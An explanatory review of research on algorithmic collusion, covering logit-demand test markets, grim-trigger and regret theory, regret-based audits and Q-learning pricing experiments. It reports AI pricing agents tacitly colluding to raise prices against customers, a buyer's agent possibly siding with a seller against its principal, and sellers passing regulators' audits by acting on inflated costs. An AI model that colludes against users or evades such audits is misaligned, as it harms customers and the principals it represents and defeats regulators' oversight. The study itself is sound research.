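# Can AI agents from competing firms collude against users? The evidence on learned cooperation

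## What collusion between rival firms' AI agents means and how it is measured

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when software at competing firms arrives at high prices and keeps them there, at customers' expense, though nobody designed it to. Suppose two competing hardware stores each let an AI assistant set their prices, one running on a model from Google and the other on a model from OpenAI. Each assistant is instructed to earn its own store as much as possible over the long run, and the two never exchange a message. Some weeks later, a drill costs 15 dollars more at both stores, although their wholesale costs haven't changed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a similar pair of stores to point out a gap in the evidence: most experiments give every store the same software, while real competitors will often buy theirs from different vendors.

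Firms used software to set prices long before language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) could do it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Firms are now starting to use language models for pricing too. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, along with Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Whether any of these tools colludes depends first on what counts as collusion.

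### Tacit and explicit collusion

Collusion has no agreed definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes it in general as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI systems, the paper uses a much broader definition that includes any unwanted cooperation between them. Here, collusion means cooperation between competitors that benefits them at the expense of users. A user is either a customer, who buys from the firms, or a principal, whom an agent represents.

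The word "unwanted" matters because the same behaviour may be welcome elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues discuss GovSim, a benchmark in which language models fish from a shared lake. The fish run out if every boat takes what suits it best, so all do better if they all hold back. Models don't do this reliably, and even the best of them kept the shared resource from collapse only 54% of the time. In game theory terms, two stores that hold back from cutting prices are doing the same thing, since each gives up a quick gain in the expectation that the other will too, and both end up richer. Restraint on the lake also starts to look like a cartel if a fishmonger has to pay more because the boats land fewer fish. Whether cooperation is unwanted therefore depends on how it affects people outside the arrangement, and an agent can learn to cooperate well without learning when it shouldn't.

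Hammond and colleagues distinguish explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) distinguishes them by whether an explicit agreement sustains the conduct. The two tests usually give the same result for human cartels, because managers who meet in a hotel to fix a price both communicate and agree. The assistants in the two hardware stores do neither. Each reacts to the other store's prices, so their collusion is tacit, if it is collusion at all. It would be explicit if they had sent each other messages about the price of drills.

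The line between explicit and tacit collusion is harder to draw with AI agents, because a price is itself a kind of message. A shop that raises its price sharply for one day and then lowers it again may be inviting its rival to follow. Hammond and colleagues add that two systems' decisions can line up through a common cause, without any messages between them. The distinction still matters a great deal in law. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argues that software that picks its own pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements in restraint of trade, even when the software colludes.

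Researchers also disagree about how much must be shown before calling an outcome collusion. Fish and colleagues adopt a broad definition, which requires only that learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes (prices or profits above the competitive level) without a human having designed them to. Calvano and colleagues think this is too loose and follow Harrington in reserving "collusion" for a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a firm that cuts its price can expect its rivals to respond in a way that costs it more than the cut brought in.

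Their example is a 2008 experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, whose algorithms chose how much to produce. The algorithms restricted output, which raises prices. But they restricted it even more when they had no memory of past play and so could not punish a rival. That looks more like a failure to learn than an understanding between rivals. Calvano and colleagues think the difference matters in practice because a firm would soon drop software that misses out on profit, but has good reason to keep software that colludes profitably. Customers pay the same high price in either case, so it seems best to distinguish supracompetitive prices from collusion. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, and collusion is one possible cause.

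### Who loses

In the hardware example, the agents earn their owners the profit they asked for, at the customer's expense. Making each agent more faithful to its own firm would not help the customer and might make things worse.

Suppose instead that the customer has an agent too. She asks it to find a drill and haggle over the price, and it agrees with the store's sales agent on a price that she would never have accepted and that it could have beaten. This time the victim is the principal, whose own agent has failed to act in her interest. The two agents don't need a secret plan for this to happen. Both may have learned in training that a closed deal counts as a success, so both do well by that measure when she overpays. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that AI collusion can arise between agents whose interests complement each other but who are "jointly misaligned",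 meaning that together they pursue something people do not want.

The two situations require different evidence. High prices in a market of sellers' agents are at least a reason to look for collusion, but a buyer's agent that pays too much may just be bad at haggling. To show that it sides with the seller's agent, one would want a comparison that holds its skill constant, such as whether it gets better deals when the seller is a fixed script making the same offers.

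### How independent the agents are

"Separately deployed" can mean several things, and a result obtained under one meaning need not hold under another.

Two competing stores may run agents built on the same model. The agents share no conversation or memory, but they share everything the model learned in training, so they tend to react alike, even without knowing that they share a model. Fish and colleagues do not tell their agents that the rival is a computer, let alone that it uses the same technology. An agent that did know might use that knowledge to decide to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument for doing so, known as superrationality, in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. A player facing a sufficiently similar opponent, such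 as, perhaps, another copy of the same model, may reason that the opponent will probably choose as it does, and that cooperating is therefore the better choice.

In a mixed market the sellers run different models or algorithms, as the two hardware stores do. Lee gives reasons why this could be better or worse for customers. Collusion without communication requires the sellers to find a common price and to predict how a rival will respond to a price cut, and both are easier when the rival makes decisions the same way. But if one model is disposed to hold prices high and another to follow, the mixture could be worse for customers than a market with either one alone. Models from different companies also probably have a good deal of background in common, because developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web.

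Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from the rewards they receive, raise a subtler problem, because they can adapt to the particular rival they train with. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues belong to separate firms and cannot communicate, but they learn together. At the midpoint of the settings the experiment covers, a pair needs 850,000 periods on average to adapt to each other and settle into stable behaviour. Testing learners against copies of themselves or their training partners is called self-play. Cross-play is a stricter test, in which two learners from separate training runs set prices against each other for the first time. Computer scientists study a related problem called zero-shot coordination, but, as Hammond and colleagues note, mostly in simple games where all players want the same thing, which rival shops do not.

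### The standard test market

To say how far prices are above the competitive level, one has to know the competitive level. Experimenters can know it because they write the demand themselves. Calvano and colleagues studied pricing algorithms in a simulated market that Fish and colleagues later took over for language models, and Lee after them. In every period all sellers post a price at the same moment, simulated customers respond, and each seller then sees everyone's prices and its own profit. Nobody tells the sellers the demand formula, which is

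$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand, and Calvano and colleagues chose it partly because it fits many real industries. The quantity that seller i sells is q_i, which can be read as its share of all potential customers. The number of sellers is n, p_i is seller i's price, a_i is the quality of its product, and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to customers. If μ is close to zero, nearly everyone buys from the cheapest seller, and if it is large, customers stay with the seller they like. A seller with unit cost c earns (p_i − c)q_i per period.

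The usual values are a = 2 for every seller, a_0 = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1. Calvano and colleagues mainly study two sellers, while Lee uses four. The numbers that follow are for four sellers.

The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its price alone. A seller who raises its price earns more on each sale and loses some customers, to the other shops or to buying nothing. With logit demand the two effects balance where

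$$p = c + \frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

and with four identical sellers this gives a price of 1.33, at which each sells 0.246. Now let one owner control all four shops. A customer who walks from one of them to the next costs this owner nothing, and only those who leave the market altogether matter. The condition becomes

$$p = c + \frac{\mu}{1-4q}$$

and the price rises to 2.05. This is the monopoly price, the best the four sellers could do if they acted as one. Each of them then earns 0.2011 per period, where competition gave it 0.0815.

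For the customers' side economists use consumer surplus, roughly the value that customers get from their purchases over and above what they pay. Under logit demand it is, up to a constant,

$$CS = \mu \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}\right)$$

This comes to about 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price, so customers lose about 0.66 per period when the price rises to the monopoly level. The sellers together gain 4 × (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.48. The remaining 0.18 goes to nobody, because the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% to 23.7%, and most of those who leave would have paid 1.33, which would have covered the cost.

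When all four sellers in this market charge high prices, each can raise its immediate profit by undercutting the others. Lee calculates that if three sellers stay at 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each of the others' falls to 0.08. Whether the cut is profitable over time depends on how the others respond and how much weight the seller gives to later profit.

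The set-up is narrow. Customers are represented by a formula and have no agents of their own, so the market can be used to measure harm to customers but not to study agents that betray a principal. The basic version also keeps cost, quality and the number of sellers fixed, which makes a high price easier to sustain than it would be in most real markets.

### Profit, price and consumer surplus

Calvano and colleagues summarise an outcome by placing average profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

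$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller, π^N the competitive profit and π^M the monopoly profit. The collusion index, Δ, is 0 under competition and 1 when the sellers earn the monopoly profit. If the four sellers earn 0.176 each on average, Δ is (0.176 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.79, which means they have captured about 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring.

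The same value of Δ can describe two very different markets, because profit falls whether sellers charge more than the monopoly price and lose customers or charge less and lose margin. In the table, all four sellers charge the same price, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas above. The price index is calculated like Δ, but with the average price in place of profit, so it is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

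| Common price | Profit per seller | Δ | Price index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.0815 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.2011 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2.31 | 0.176 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.19 |
| 2.71 | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.05 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 | 0.02 |

A Δ of 0.79 can thus correspond to a consumer surplus of 0.59 or 0.19. Worse, a Δ of zero, which looks like healthy competition, also occurs at a price of 2.71, where customers have lost nearly all the surplus they could get from the market. A negative Δ may mean that sellers are in a price war or that they are charging so much that they have driven customers away.

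This was hardly a problem for Calvano and colleagues. Their algorithms choose from 15 prices, the highest of which is only just above the monopoly price, so a low Δ could only come from low prices. Very small positive values of Δ mean little on this grid, because Δ is already about 0.12 if the sellers settle on the nearest available price above the competitive one. Language models, by contrast, can set any price within wide bounds. Lee allows anything from 0 to 5, and prices in some of the markets in that experiment became fixed at 3.00. Fish and colleagues also report prices above the monopoly level in some runs.

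Reporting a price index alongside Δ shows whether a market's prices are above or below the monopoly price. But the index can be misleading if it averages sellers' prices without weighting them by sales. If three sellers charge 1.33 and a fourth charges 5.00, the average price is 2.25 and the price index is about 1.27, which looks worse than monopoly. Yet almost nobody buys from the fourth seller, and consumer surplus is still 0.95. Consumer surplus is therefore the most reliable measure of whether customers are worse off, while Δ and the price index help explain how that happened. Lee reports all three.

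None of the three measures distinguishes collusion from a failure to learn, because they depend only on where prices ended up, not on what keeps them there. To find out what keeps them there, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others respond. Even the three measures are hard to calculate outside the laboratory. Researchers don't know the exact demand formula for a real product, and firms do not publish their costs, so both benchmarks have to be estimated. Studies of real markets often use a cruder measure, such as the margin between the retail and wholesale prices of petrol.

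## What game theory and learning theory predict

### The threat that holds prices up

High prices would not last in the standard test market if it opened for only one period. Real sellers meet repeatedly, so rivals can punish a price cut later. Suppose all four sellers charge the monopoly price as long as everyone has always done so, but charge the competitive price forever after any price cut. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy. A seller considering a cut must weigh one period of very high profit against lower profits in every period that follows.

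As before, π^M and π^N are a seller's monopoly and competitive profits. Let π^D be its profit in the period when it undercuts the others. The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar of profit next period. It is lower for an impatient seller, and also for one that thinks the market may soon close. Holding the price earns π^M in every period, which is worth π^M/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting earns π^D once and π^N ever after. So holding the price is at least as good when

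$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

In the four-seller market, π^M is 0.2011 and π^N is 0.0815. The cut to 1.50 in Lee's example is deeper than necessary. With three rivals at 2.05, the fourth seller's best price is about 1.605, which wins it 59% of all potential customers and a profit of 0.355. The threshold is therefore (0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. A seller does not gain by undercutting its rivals as long as a dollar next period is worth at least 56 cents today. If a period is a day or a week, almost every business is more patient than that.

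With two sellers instead of four, the threshold falls to about 0.39, because a seller that cuts its price has fewer customers to win from rivals. It also falls to about 0.39 if the four sellers aim for a price of 1.78 instead of the full monopoly price. If rivals take k periods to notice a cut, the condition applies to δ^k instead of δ, so a ten-period delay raises the required δ from 0.56 to 0.94. Software that checks rivals' prices every hour shortens this delay, which is enough to make collusion easier to sustain.

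The threat is also credible, because once the others have dropped to the competitive price, no seller can do better than to charge it too. But the argument needs an uncertain end. If all sellers knew which period was the last, none would refrain from undercutting in it, so none would refrain in the period before, and so on back to the first. Lee tells the agents only that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a version of the argument for markets of known length, but it needs a one-period game with several equilibria, so that sellers still have something to lose near the end. The test market has only one equilibrium if sellers can choose any price.

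Grim trigger is one example of a general result, the folk theorem. Roughly, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can give them any feasible set of average profits in which each gets more than it could secure for itself against hostile rivals. The possible outcomes include monopoly pricing, competitive pricing and everything in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theorem "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The threshold of 0.56 is the condition under which four sellers who already play grim trigger have no reason to stop. It doesn't explain how four programs that cannot talk to each other would come to play it.

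### Two kinds of regret

Researchers who work on selection study where a particular type of learner can end up. Much of this work uses regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by pricing differently if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. External regret is the extra profit the seller would have made by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret, also known as calibrated or internal regret, is the extra profit it would have made by replacing one of the prices it used with another price every time it used it. An algorithm has no regret of a given kind if its average regret per period shrinks to zero whatever the rivals do. Algorithms of both types exist, and having no swap regret is the stronger property.

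Prices can depend on this difference. Nisan and Zerah (2026) describe a pricing pattern in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a simple example can illustrate. Two sellers have no costs, their customers always buy from one or the other, and the competitive price is 2. In every eleven periods, both sellers charge 10 ten times and 100 once, always matching each other's price. They share the customers equally, so each earns 50 from the ten periods at 10 and 50 from the one at 100, for a total of 100. At the competitive price, each would have earned 11.

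Neither seller could have earned more than the 100 it made by charging a single price throughout, so neither has any external regret. At about 95.5, a seller would win nearly every customer in the period when its rival charges 100 but none in the other ten, and it would earn about 94. At about 8.2, it would win most of the customers in every period and earn about 79. Both sellers do have plenty of swap regret, because replacing 100 with 95.5 in the eleventh period would have earned either of them 94 instead of 50 in that period.

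Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers in this market can sustain such a pattern above any given price, and that some algorithms without external regret will settle into it. This is again an existence proof. When they ran two textbook algorithms of this kind for a million periods in the usual two-seller market, prices went to the competitive level.

A seller without swap regret has much less room to keep prices high. Consider a homogeneous-goods market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Suppose 10.00 is the highest price that either seller still charges regularly. A seller who charges it makes a sale only when the rival also charges 10.00, and then gets half the customers. At 9.99 it would have gotten all of them. If the rival was always cheaper, the seller sold nothing at 10.00 and would have sold something at some lower price. In either case,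 a seller who keeps charging 10.00 has swap regret. Once both sellers have given up 10.00, the same reasoning applies to 9.99, and so on down until undercutting is no longer profitable. According to Bichler and colleagues, two learners without swap regret can each earn at most the margin of a single step on the price grid.

In simulations, common algorithms also mostly end up in the competitive region, including several without this guarantee. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 markets without an algorithm called UCB were in the competitive region. UCB picks the price that looks best on an optimistic estimate, and two copies of it stayed near the highest price allowed.

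### Learners that provably end near the competitive price

The homogeneous-goods market is an extreme case because the smallest undercut wins every customer. In the logit market used in the pricing experiments, a seller keeps some of its customers when a rival is cheaper. Nisan and Zerah show that, for a large class of learners, this does not make collusion easier to sustain.

A price is called empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every period so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, in the long run, it almost never charges such a price. This condition is weak. All no-swap-regret algorithms satisfy it, and so do mean-based algorithms, which include many standard methods and learn to drop any price with a clearly worse average record.

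The proof works by elimination, which the two-seller version of the test market illustrates. The competitive price there is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. If neither seller ever charges more than 1.93, the best reply to a rival at 1.93 is 1.66, and the best reply to a cheaper rival is lower still. So 1.66 earns more than any higher price whatever the rival does, and both learners in time stop charging more than 1.66. The best reply to a rival at this new maximum is 1.55, and repeating the step lowers the maximum to 1.51 and then 1.49. A similar process removes prices that are too low. On a grid whose prices are at most ε apart, only prices within 2ε of the competitive price remain, and the two learners charge these in all but a vanishing share of periods.

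The result requires both sellers to be domination-avoiding, and the pricing theorem covers two identical sellers who choose from a finite grid. The tolerance can also matter on a coarse grid. With 15 prices spaced evenly from 1.47 to 1.93, 2ε is about 0.065, which still allows a collusion index of about 0.23. The theorem also describes prices only in the limit, with no bound on how long they take to get there. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for two mean-based learners in the homogeneous-goods market and does bound the number of periods, but the bound grows like k^{3k} for k price levels, which is 20^{60} for 20 levels. Real convergence is much faster, but a bound this large gives customers no useful guarantee.

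The most important condition is short-sightedness. A domination-avoiding learner cannot accept a loss now for a gain later. It acts as though δ were zero, which is below any patience threshold. The Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues, a type of reinforcement learner, estimate how each price affects later profits as well as immediate ones. Each can therefore learn that a price cut today leads to a period of low profits. Nisan and Zerah stress that this foresight, not memory, puts Q-learners outside their theorem, because a domination-avoiding learner that also remembers the last period's prices is still domination-avoiding. Language models told to maximise long-run profit presumably fall outside it too, at least if they follow the instruction. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its result. Agents that ignore how their rivals will react cannot collude with each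 other, but firms have an obvious reason to want agents that take those reactions into account.

### High prices without punishment

So far, the theory supports economists who use "collusion" only for schemes of reward and punishment. They think prices stay high either because sellers fear retaliation or because someone is failing to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that there is a third possibility.

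Their market has two sellers with identical products and no costs. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the customer always buys from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller uses any algorithm without external regret. The second draws its price each period from a fixed probability distribution, regardless of what the first does, so it cannot make threats.

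Suppose the second seller draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 1/2. A no-regret learner settles on that price and earns 1/4 per period. The second seller makes the sale whenever its draw is below 1/2 and earns 1/8. Customers pay 3/8 of the monopoly price on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

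The second seller can do better by choosing a different distribution. It can spread its prices so that the learner earns about 1/e, or 0.37, at any price between 0.37 and 1. If it then shifts the distribution slightly toward higher prices, the learner settles just below 1. The second seller undercuts it in most periods and also earns about 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically, for up to 200 price levels. They prove only that both profits stay above some fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however fine the price grid. The fraction they derive for the second seller is only about 0.01.

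Both sellers gain from this. If the first seller's algorithm also has no swap regret, the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms: neither seller can gain by switching, up to an error that vanishes over time. This is consistent with Nisan and Zerah, because the second seller is not domination-avoiding. In the uniform example, every price it draws above 1/2 is wasted, and if the first seller kept charging 1/2, the second would earn nearly four times as much by always charging 0.49.

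The other seller doesn't cut its price, because the learner would follow it down. This response is arguably a punishment, with the threat moved into the learner's ordinary behaviour, but nobody built it in as a threat. The learner cuts its price because that is profitable at the time, as any competitor would. A law against algorithms that punish price cuts would have to ban ordinary learning to catch this pair. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover strategies without explicit threats. The case for this is strong from the customers' side, since they pay near-monopoly prices either way. The result also suggests that regulators should look at how sellers price against the market they face instead of searching their code for threats.

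### An audit based on regret

Hartline and colleagues had already proposed a test of this kind. They consider a seller non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market conditions it faced, which they measure by swap regret. They prefer this test to inspecting source code, which reveals little when the algorithm is a neural network, and to running the algorithm in simulated markets, which can miss collusion if the firm hides the inputs that trigger it.

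External regret would not be enough, as one of their examples shows. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and their competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise customers who place a low value on both products, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret. Sellers can still use information about customers or demand without incurring swap regret. A hotel may charge more on weekdays if demand is higher then, provided that each price is a good one for the days on which it applies.

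For every period, the audit needs the probability the algorithm gave each possible price, the price it then posted, and the quantity it sold. The regulator uses the probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned, giving more weight to sales at prices the seller rarely charged. The original test therefore requires the seller to charge every possible price occasionally. A language model that returns only a price, as Lee's agents do, doesn't provide these probabilities unless someone estimates them by asking it repeatedly.

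The test also needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues derive the number of periods

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^{2}$$

for k price levels, a highest price p̄, a margin of error ε, a confidence level of 1 − α and a minimum probability π̲ for each price. With 15 prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, it takes about 17 billion periods to estimate regret to within 5% of the highest price at 95% confidence. A shop that changed its price every minute would need more than 30,000 years. The formula allows for demand that changes arbitrarily from one period to the next, so a sharper analysis might reduce the number. As the test stands, however, it adds the margin of error to the seller's estimated regret, and a seller with too little data fails however honestly it competes.

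Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement to charge every price. When the data don't show how a price would have sold, their version assumes the highest regret consistent with the observed sales. They concede that the audit still suits only online markets with very frequent transactions.

If a seller passes the audit, its prices were close to best replies for some cost the regulator considers plausible. If every seller passes with its true cost, prices must be near the competitive level. A pass by one seller proves much less. In the market of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a first seller whose algorithm has no swap regret would pass while customers paid 0.74. The 2025 paper responds that the second seller would fail, which is right, but the regulator then has to audit both. A failure is also ambiguous, because a firm with a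 poor algorithm fails too. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they consider good algorithms easy to obtain.

The more serious objection is that sellers can pass the test while charging high prices. The regulator does not know a seller's costs, so a seller can act as though they were higher than they are. In the four-seller market, 2.05 is the monopoly price at the true unit cost of 1, but it is also the competitive price for four sellers whose unit cost is 1.75. If the regulator considers 1.75 plausible, sellers can pass while charging the full monopoly price, except during the occasional experiments the test requires. To pass at a price of 1.78, which gives them about 79% of the gain from collusion, they only need the regulator to consider a cost of 1.46 plausible.

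This can happen without any intent to deceive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang ran the audit on simulated Q-learners that knew their true costs and had reached supracompetitive prices. The learners showed high regret when the regulator's range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, and low regret when the range extended far above their true costs. The 2024 paper treats such cases as a problem that competition law faced before algorithms. The later paper recommends that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and suggests that vendors of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

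## Pricing experiments with reinforcement learning

Much of the laboratory evidence on algorithmic collusion comes from experiments with Q-learning. The theorems that predict competitive prices do not cover this algorithm. It was designed in 1989 for problems with a single decision-maker, but economists later had several Q-learners set prices against each other.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

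A Q-learner keeps a table of numbers. In the basic experiment of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers each choose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, and each remembers only the two prices from the previous period. There are therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Each seller's table has a row for each state and a column for each price, so it has 3,375 cells. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), is the seller's estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price a in state s and afterwards always charges the price with the highest estimate.

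To set a price, the seller goes to the row for last period's prices and picks the column with the highest number. It then observes its profit π and the new state s′, and corrects the one cell it used:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate α determines how much weight the new observation gets. The discount factor δ is 0.95 in the basic experiment.

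Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78. Each earns about 0.32 per period, which is worth about 6.45 in total if it continues forever. One seller's table puts the value of cutting to 1.62 at 6.50, so it cuts, and earns 0.354 in that period. But the best entry in the row for the new state is only 5.80, because low profits have usually followed that state. With α = 0.15, the cell for the cut changes to 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 5.80), or about 6.40. Staying at 1.78 now looks better than cutting. The table contains no description of the rival, so if the rival punishes price cuts, this appears only as low values in the states that follow a cut.

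A seller that always charged the price that looks best would never find out about the others, so it also has to explore. In period t it ignores the table and picks a random price with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value Calvano and colleagues use most, the seller sets its price at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million. It visits each cell about 20 times through random exploration alone.

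Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment, under fairly mild conditions. This guarantee does not extend to two sellers who learn at the same time, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### What the sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 periods with little exploration and several million with a lot. The average collusion index Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. For the combination they examined most closely, the average was 0.85, and both sellers' prices were constant in 64% of sessions. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two periods.

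High prices survived most changes to the market. Δ fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, although three sellers got close to 0.75 with more time to explore. It was 0.80 when demand varied at random and above 0.77 when the products were identical. The most damaging change was a competitor that entered and left at random, which brought Δ below 0.60.

Two further experiments suggest that poor learning alone does not explain the high prices. When δ was only 0.35, Δ dropped to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the coarse price grid can produce by itself. Sellers without memory also earned little more than the grid explains. A punishment scheme needs both foresight and memory, so prices should fall when either is lacking, and they fell roughly as expected.

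In this market both sellers set prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had them take turns. In alternating-price models, a seller keeps its price for two periods, and its rival sets a price halfway through. Each seller then needs to know only the rival's current price, so a table with 15 prices would have 15 rows instead of 225. Klein also found supracompetitive prices, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that the result was sensitive to how fine the price grid was. Calvano and colleagues doubt that taking turns is realistic for software that can change a price at any time, and they think that holding a price for two periods probably makes coordination easier. Since Q-learners reach high prices in both versions, taking turns doesn't seem to be necessary.

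### Forcing one seller to undercut

To find out what keeps prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of sellers settle and then, for one period, made one seller charge the most profitable price given its rival's current price. The rival kept following its own table, and the first seller went back to its table in the next period.

On average, the rival responded with a large price cut. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, it cut to about 1.54, largely regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions, and it cost the seller that made it about 3–4% of its discounted profit. Grim-trigger strategies, which respond to a price cut by keeping prices low permanently, did not appear. Calvano and colleagues explain that an exploring seller would eventually have triggered one by accident,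 leaving both sellers stuck at low prices.

They saw particularly good evidence of punishment in the fact that, after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further in the next period before raising them again. They argue that a system that was only returning to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

The pattern is easy to reproduce, but researchers disagree about what it means. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the test with 80 training runs and again found a drop in price followed by a gradual return. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs and saw the rival cut its price in 1,013 of them. Their sellers had settled at an average price of about 1.78, which corresponds to a price index of 0.67. Two sellers who both charge this price have a Δ of about 0.87, close to the 0.85 of the original experiment.

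### Punishment or incomplete learning

Sellers can reach high prices without any punishment if they don't know what a lower price would earn. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) studied sellers that also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge, using the profit each would have earned given the rival's actual price. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this brings prices down to the competitive level when the sellers are short-sighted. Those sellers' prices had been high because they had not evaluated the alternatives. A real firm could use this method only if it had a decent estimate of demand.

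Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace a similar result to the learning rule. In a simple case, two sellers without memory choose between a high and a low price. While both charge the low price, both earn little and lower their estimates of its profit. They may then switch to the high price at about the same time and earn more. Each attributes its profit to the high price, though it also depended on the other's switch. If one goes back to the low price, it does well at first, but the other soon follows, their estimates for the low price fall again, and both return to the high one. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two sellers' estimates "spontaneous coupling". Nisan and Zerah's theorem doesn't rule it out, because a seller with outdated estimates can keep charging a price that has done worse than another.

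Randomness in how sellers choose prices can prevent collusion. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies bandit learners, which have no memory of past prices and see only the profit from the price they charged. Two copies of a deterministic bandit learner always end up colluding, in the paper's broad sense of the word, but two learners from a large class that keeps some randomness never do in the long run. This class includes sellers that never stop charging a random price in a fixed share of periods. The sellers of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, try random prices less and less often until they practically stop.

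Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, go further and argue, as Lee summarises them, that insufficient exploration can produce outcomes that only look collusive. Calvano and colleagues' results are good evidence against the simplest version of this argument. In their experiment, Δ tended to be highest where exploration was extensive, and began to fall only when they extended it very far. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso refined the grid from 15 to 200 prices without adding training time, so each cell got much less exploration. The price index fell to 0.23, but it should have risen if a shortage of exploration were the whole explanation.

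In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues also distinguish genuine collusion from spurious high prices. They count their original result as genuine because sellers respond to price cuts and prices depend on δ. They call high prices spurious when they result from starting every cell with an over-optimistic value. Their 2020 paper seems to include a spurious case, in which sellers with high starting values and no random exploration colluded almost perfectly.

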